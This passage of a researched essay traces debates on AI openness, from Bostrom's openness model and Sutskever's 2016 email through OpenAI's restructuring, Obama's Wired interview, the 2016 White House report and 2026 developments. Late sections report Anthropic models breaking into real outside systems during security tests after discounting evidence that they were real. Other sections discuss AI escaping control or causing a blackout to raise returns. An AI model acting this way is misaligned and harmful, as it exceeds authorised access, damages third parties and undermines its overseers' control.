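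In return, openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, as Musk had argued. Even this has an exception, which Bostrom illustrated with a simple model. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. The chances of finding all of them within *y* years are:

lone researcher: (1 − e^(−ry))^k

group of n researchers: (1 − e^(−rny))^k

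With *r* at 0.01 and one year of work, a group of ten is about 9.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find a single missing idea, but about 875 times as likely to find three. A small group therefore has a much better chance against a large one under openness, when only the last idea is left to find, than under secrecy, when each group must find every idea itself. If that last idea set off an intelligence explosion on existing hardware, openness would have made it more likely that a handful of people ended up in charge.

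Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code will build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw. Even if AIs did balance one another, they might not protect humans, just as competition among modern humans did not protect the other hominids. Some technologies may also favour attackers. If a cheap engineered microbe could wreck the natural environment and there were no affordable defence, each additional person able to make one would add to the danger, even if most people were decent.

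His verdict on other kinds of openness was kinder:

- Safety methods: sharing them is good, as long as it does not give away too much else.
- Capabilities and forecasts: the effect is mixed, because society can prepare better but rivals may race harder.
- Goals and governance: openness is generally welcome, because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners.

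In *Clopen AI*, Victoria Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that papers are safer to share than code, since even experts struggle to rebuild a working system from a written description. She suggested publishing the part of the code that defines an AI's objective, so that the public could check it, and withholding the part used to achieve that objective.

Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and they depend partly on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want openness, because faster progress might let some of them live to enjoy the benefits. If future generations count equally, avoiding extinction should matter most, and he judged a closer race to be harmful by that measure.

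### Sutskever's email

OpenAI gave its best answer to Alexander in private. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might be very dangerous. A trial document published by Internal Tech Emails (2026) identifies him as the sender. Hassabis was not neutral, since he ran the laboratory that OpenAI had set out to rival, but he made the same objection as Alexander.

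Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

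Sutskever's plan is a good response to Alexander, because if a laboratory stops publishing in time, Dr. Amoral has nothing important to download. Bostrom considered the same plan and thought it might bring the early benefits of openness without the later drawbacks. He also pointed out that if a laboratory can stop being open whenever it likes, nobody has a firm reason to believe that it will share advanced AI. The founders had told the public that wide access would protect people from whoever owned the technology. Under Sutskever's plan, OpenAI would own it, and everyone else would have to trust OpenAI to pass on the benefits.

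Reporters could not have quoted the email in 2016 because it was a private exchange among the founders, which OpenAI first published on 5 March 2024 to show that Musk had known what he was agreeing to. But Brockman and Musk were willing to tell Wired that OpenAI might later hold some work back. On 21 March 2016, Brockman told Musk that he had given an interview for a Wired article on OpenAI and that a fact checker had asked whether the laboratory was giving away all its research. Brockman proposed answering that this seemed best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and Musk approved the answer.

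Brockman did not name the article, though the date suggests that it was Metz's. It is not known whether he sent the answer or whether Wired used it. But the magazine had asked the right question a month before Metz's article appeared, and Brockman was prepared to tell it much of the truth. His draft presented openness as a judgement about what would most benefit the world and left out recruitment, though Sutskever had also called openness a way to attract staff.

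### The for-profit company and the lawsuit

OpenAI changed because it needed money before it changed because of any dangerous discovery. In early 2017 its leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power a year, far more than they expected to raise in donations. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published messages from that year in which Musk discussed a for-profit structure. OpenAI maintains that he demanded majority ownership and full control, and that the other founders refused. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

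In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake. In October 2025 it converted that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board.

OpenAI had by then also stopped releasing its most capable models for anyone to download, citing safety and competition. In 2015 Altman had wanted there to be many AIs so that no single organisation could dominate, but by October 2022 he had come to see openness as a way to hold rivals back. In an email to the board that month, which Willison (2026) reproduced from the trial record, he proposed releasing a small model that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models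 and make it harder for new efforts to find funding.

Alexander has also softened, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he calls himself neutral on models that anyone can download. He argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so amateurs are not spoiling something the big companies have under control. He estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would leave some time to prepare if the open ones became dangerous.

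Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they had betrayed the founding mission and turned to making money behind his back. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that because Musk had missed the three-year deadline, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

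## Obama's guest-edited issue and the interview on AI

On 12 October 2016, while OpenAI's founders were planning for general AI, the White House published a report that treated it as a distant prospect. Barack Obama took much the same view in an interview that Wired put online that day. The next day he hosted a conference in Pittsburgh on the theme of the Wired issue he had guest-edited.

### How the issue came about

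In the spring of 2016 one of Obama's advisers approached Scott Dadich about working with Wired. Dadich wanted something more ambitious than a question-and-answer piece, so he went to Washington and invited the president to edit the November issue. *How Wired was guest edited by President Obama* (Roush, 2016) quotes his account. Dadich called Obama a "kindred spirit" and wrote "This isn't about politics", adding that Wired was not trying to get anyone elected. The president's team had pages of ideas about climate change, Mars and personalised medicine, and the two sides settled on the word "frontiers".

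Wired announced on 30 August that Obama would guest-edit an issue. It said he would be the first sitting president to guest-edit a magazine and called him "a relentless optimist", according to AFP's *Obama to guest-edit issue of Wired magazine* (2016). The White House announced its Frontiers Conference at the same time. In a later notice, the White House (2016) said that the Wired issue had inspired some of the conference's topics. It divided the programme into personal, local, national, global and interplanetary frontiers and put AI under "national", with speakers from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and several universities.

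Dadich wrote that he had wanted Wired to "collaborate with the president". The interview on AI was unusual because Obama, who answered the questions, was also the issue's guest editor.

### The interview

Obama chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him, and Dadich moderated, as MIT News reported. Wired published a condensed version on its website, according to Firstpost's *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted part of it on his blog, in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (2016). One of his readers copied out the opening lines, in which Wired asked who controls AI, whether it will take people's jobs and whether it is dangerous.

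Obama began by distinguishing specialised AI from general AI. Specialised AI was already used in medicine, transport and the electricity supply. People knew general AI from films in which computers become smarter than humans and then drug them or plug them into the Matrix. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quoted him as saying that his science advisers had given him the impression that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that". He still thought the idea worth considering, because it raised questions about choice and free will that also applied to specialised AI.

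MIRI quoted a further passage, in which Obama mentioned Elon Musk's concern about superintelligence and saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general AI on the horizon. He said it might be three or five decades away, or might never come. If people could see the signs, he expected that their children or grandchildren "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". The Washington Examiner and Crosbie, in *Obama Reassures USA*, reported that the president was not very worried, but neither mentioned the benchmarks or that he wanted somebody to keep watch.

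Watching for benchmarks helps only if the warning comes early enough for people to work out how to control general AI before it arrives. Bostrom had warned that there might not be enough time.

Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. Another of Schneier's readers quoted his example of an algorithm with the instruction "Go penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles". If that was its only job and it was good at teaching itself, Obama said, "then you've got problems". Such a program would be specialised AI, so he could take the danger seriously without expecting general AI soon.

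Obama said that people usually imagine security as armour or walls, but that he increasingly looked to medicine. Walls can't stop an airborne flu, so countries need public health systems that notice outbreaks early and procedures for making vaccines quickly. He thought the same approach might help against cyberattacks and "AI threats". His benchmarks for general AI also rely on early detection and quick response. This approach works well against dangers that start small, but less well if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

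On jobs, Obama said AI could create enormous prosperity but also suppress wages and increase inequality. Earlier that year, he had warned that many Americans earning $20 an hour or less might lose their jobs to AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial ‘white male’ intelligence and the kinks*.

Obama used self-driving cars to raise the question of values. He said they could greatly reduce road deaths, but a car might have to either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" he asked.

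Ito's main message was that AI no longer concerned only computer scientists. "It's also very much a societal thing," he told MIT News. In the interview he complained that many of the people building AI expected machines to sort out "the messy stuff like politics and society". Most of them were white men, and he asked whether AI should have their values. He wanted the Media Lab to connect computer scientists with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers. He also pointed out that most of the billion-dollar laboratories now belonged to businesses, whereas in the past academics would have led such research with government help. Obama regretted that society had become less committed to basic research.

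The White House report published that day included figures on the lack of diversity, though SiliconANGLE thought nobody had raised the issue before. Women made up 13.7 per cent of participants at one of the largest AI research conferences in 2015, and their share of computer science graduates had fallen from 37 per cent in 1984 to 18 per cent. Ito's question was good, but it belongs to what Bostrom called the political problem. Even a representative group of developers would have to get a machine to follow the values they had chosen.

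### *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*

A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, wrote *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after five public workshops and 161 responses to its request for information. Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed the covering letter. The report called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's general intelligence in the next 20 years. The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

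The evidence the council cited does not support that much confidence. In one survey, half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Few of that half can have thought it very unlikely by 2036. The council also cited a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that those made more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It used the poor record of AI forecasting mainly to warn against optimism. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But a poor forecasting record is also a reason to doubt a forecast that something will not happen.

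Most of the report was about narrow AI. The council wanted existing agencies to regulate products that contained AI, as the Department of Transportation was doing with self-driving cars and drones. Officials were to check first whether current rules covered a risk, and adapt the rules if not.

On safety, the council reproduced the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the workshops. It suggested that the overall problem was how to give intelligent machines common sense. A lack of common sense explains the robot that puts a wet mop in a socket, but not the one that switches off its own vision. The second robot may understand its situation perfectly well, but it has the wrong goal.

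### The argument that policy should be the same either way

The council acknowledged that superintelligent machines might escape human control and even cause extinction. It still concluded that long-term concerns of this kind "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument runs as follows:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for its risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks of today's systems, and to fund research on more advanced AI and how to manage it.
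3. The government should do all this even if the fears about superintelligence are unfounded.
4. In the near to medium term, therefore, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.

A simple formula shows what the conclusion requires. If *p* is the probability that the fears are justified, then:

expected value of a policy = p × (its value if they are justified) + (1 − p) × (its value if they are not)

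If one policy is best in both cases, *p* makes no difference, and officials need not settle the argument about superintelligence.

Some safety work does fit this description. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later invented reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It came out of research on aligning AI with human wishes, and companies adopted it because it makes chatbots more useful.

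The argument fails for anything that is worth doing in only one of the two cases. Suppose a research programme on controlling superintelligence costs $1 billion, roughly what the US government spent on all unclassified AI research in 2015, and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if the fears are justified but achieve nothing if they are not. The programme is worth its cost if *p* is above 1 in 1,000, so a government should fund it if it puts *p* at 1 in 100 but not if it puts *p* at 1 in 10,000. The council recommended long-term research without naming a sum, so it did not have to estimate *p*.

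It did not fully follow its own argument either, since it recommended that officials watch for milestones on the way to general AI, at home and abroad, and that industry tell the government when one was likely to be reached soon. An official who was sure that the fears were baseless would have much less reason to do this.

The council also recognized that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. Nine months earlier, Ilya Sutskever had told his fellow founders that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. If a laboratory did so, outsiders would lose track of its progress just when the milestones began to matter. The government could have prevented this by requiring companies to report their progress, but few people would support such a law unless they took the long-term fears seriously. The right policy on reporting therefore does depend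 on whether those fears are justified.

### Reception

MIRI called the report "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, liked it for nearly the opposite reason. Bundy (2017) wrote in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* that it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", meaning the worry that general AI will surpass humans and replace them as the dominant species. Both reactions had some basis in the report, because the council discussed the subject seriously for about a page and then advised policymakers to leave it mostly alone.

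Bundy was more critical of the sections on narrow AI. He expected AI to destroy jobs faster than society could adjust, perhaps with a period of mass unemployment, and he noted predictions that professionals as well as low-skilled workers would suffer. He complained that the council had not explained how a doctor could take responsibility for a diagnosis that a machine could not justify, and that it had ignored the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect.

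Bundy also thought the public needed to understand the difference between narrow and general AI. People who hear that a machine is world-class at Go naturally assume it could at least drive a car. He said the report did nothing about this. That is a little harsh, since the council explained the distinction in print and Obama explained it to Wired's readers on the same day.

### The forecasts after ten years

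Ten years of the council's 20-year forecast have passed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. General AI has therefore not arrived, and the forecast may still prove correct in 2036, but "very unlikely" now looks much too confident. Christiano thinks that, unless developers slow down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

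AI has already reached some of the milestones that researchers told the White House to watch for. One was a single method that could do work which previously needed several. Another was a model that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then apply what it had learned to Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Language models now do all of this. The council had thought it infeasible to generalise a narrow system, but these models began with the narrow task of predicting the next word of a text.

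The warning about secrecy was justified. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the White House workshop ten years earlier.

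Obama was right to worry about computer security. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems, which helped set off a wave of public concern about extinction, according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). In several of the cases, Anthropic's models had been told during security tests that everything was simulated. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These incidents involved both hacking, which officials in 2016 had treated as a near-term risk, and machines slipping out of control, which they had treated as speculative. That supports the council's view that work on present dangers also prepares for later ones.

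The council's forecast about jobs has been less accurate. It expected automation to hurt lower-wage workers most, but much of the concern in 2026 is about office work and the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. France's central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

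None of this amounts to the mass unemployment that Bundy feared, though some officials take the possibility seriously. In his February 2026 speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a "jobless boom" as one possible scenario (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI doomsday where many workers are ‘essentially unemployable’ is totally possible*). He opened the speech by saying that the labour market was stabilising.

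### Obama's later statements and the bills in Congress

After leaving office, Obama talked about AI mostly in connection with work. Kowitt (2017) reported his concern in May 2017 in *Why Barack Obama Is Worried About the Future of Work*. In November 2023 he told The Verge's podcast that "we are going to have to think about jobs and the economy differently", as quoted in Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*. In April 2025, at Hamilton College in New York State, he said that AI could code better than 60 or 70 per cent of coders. Black Enterprise's *Former President Barack Obama Weighs In On The Human Touch Vs. AI* quoted this correctly but also misstated it as coding "60% to 70% better than humans".

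In 2026 Obama told young leaders that AI would be more disruptive than social media and needed "some public regulatory structure", according to the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*. At a private fundraiser on 10 September, he said that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous. He urged Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to prepare a framework for a public debate if the party won the House in November. Two days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow their work on capabilities, and Altman and Musk agreed.

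President Donald Trump replied that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", but conceded that there could be guardrails. The Associated Press's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) also quoted him as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Obama gave his fullest account at Colgate University on 18 September. According to InternetUA's *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (2026), he said that AI was entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, in which models do a growing share of the work of improving themselves. He would not rule out a superintelligence escaping human control but, as in 2016, he was more worried about nearer dangers. He feared that criminals might use AI to make biological weapons, and that a system told to maximise investment returns might cause a blackout to increase them. His 2016 nuclear example depended on somebody giving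 the machine a malicious order, whereas in the blackout example the order is harmless and the danger comes from how the machine carries it out, the problem Bostrom and Amodei had written about.

Obama welcomed the companies' willingness to slow down but said that voluntary limits could not replace regulation, any more than they could in aviation or medicine. Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation* reported that he wanted federal safety laws.

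The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In 2016, by contrast, the council wanted existing agencies to deal with AI product by product. A transport agency can regulate a self-driving car, but it has no authority over a model that writes software, gives medical advice and operates other programs.

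The government could not wait for the benchmarks and then act, because most of the measures in one of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start, six months longer than the period covered by Christiano's estimate.
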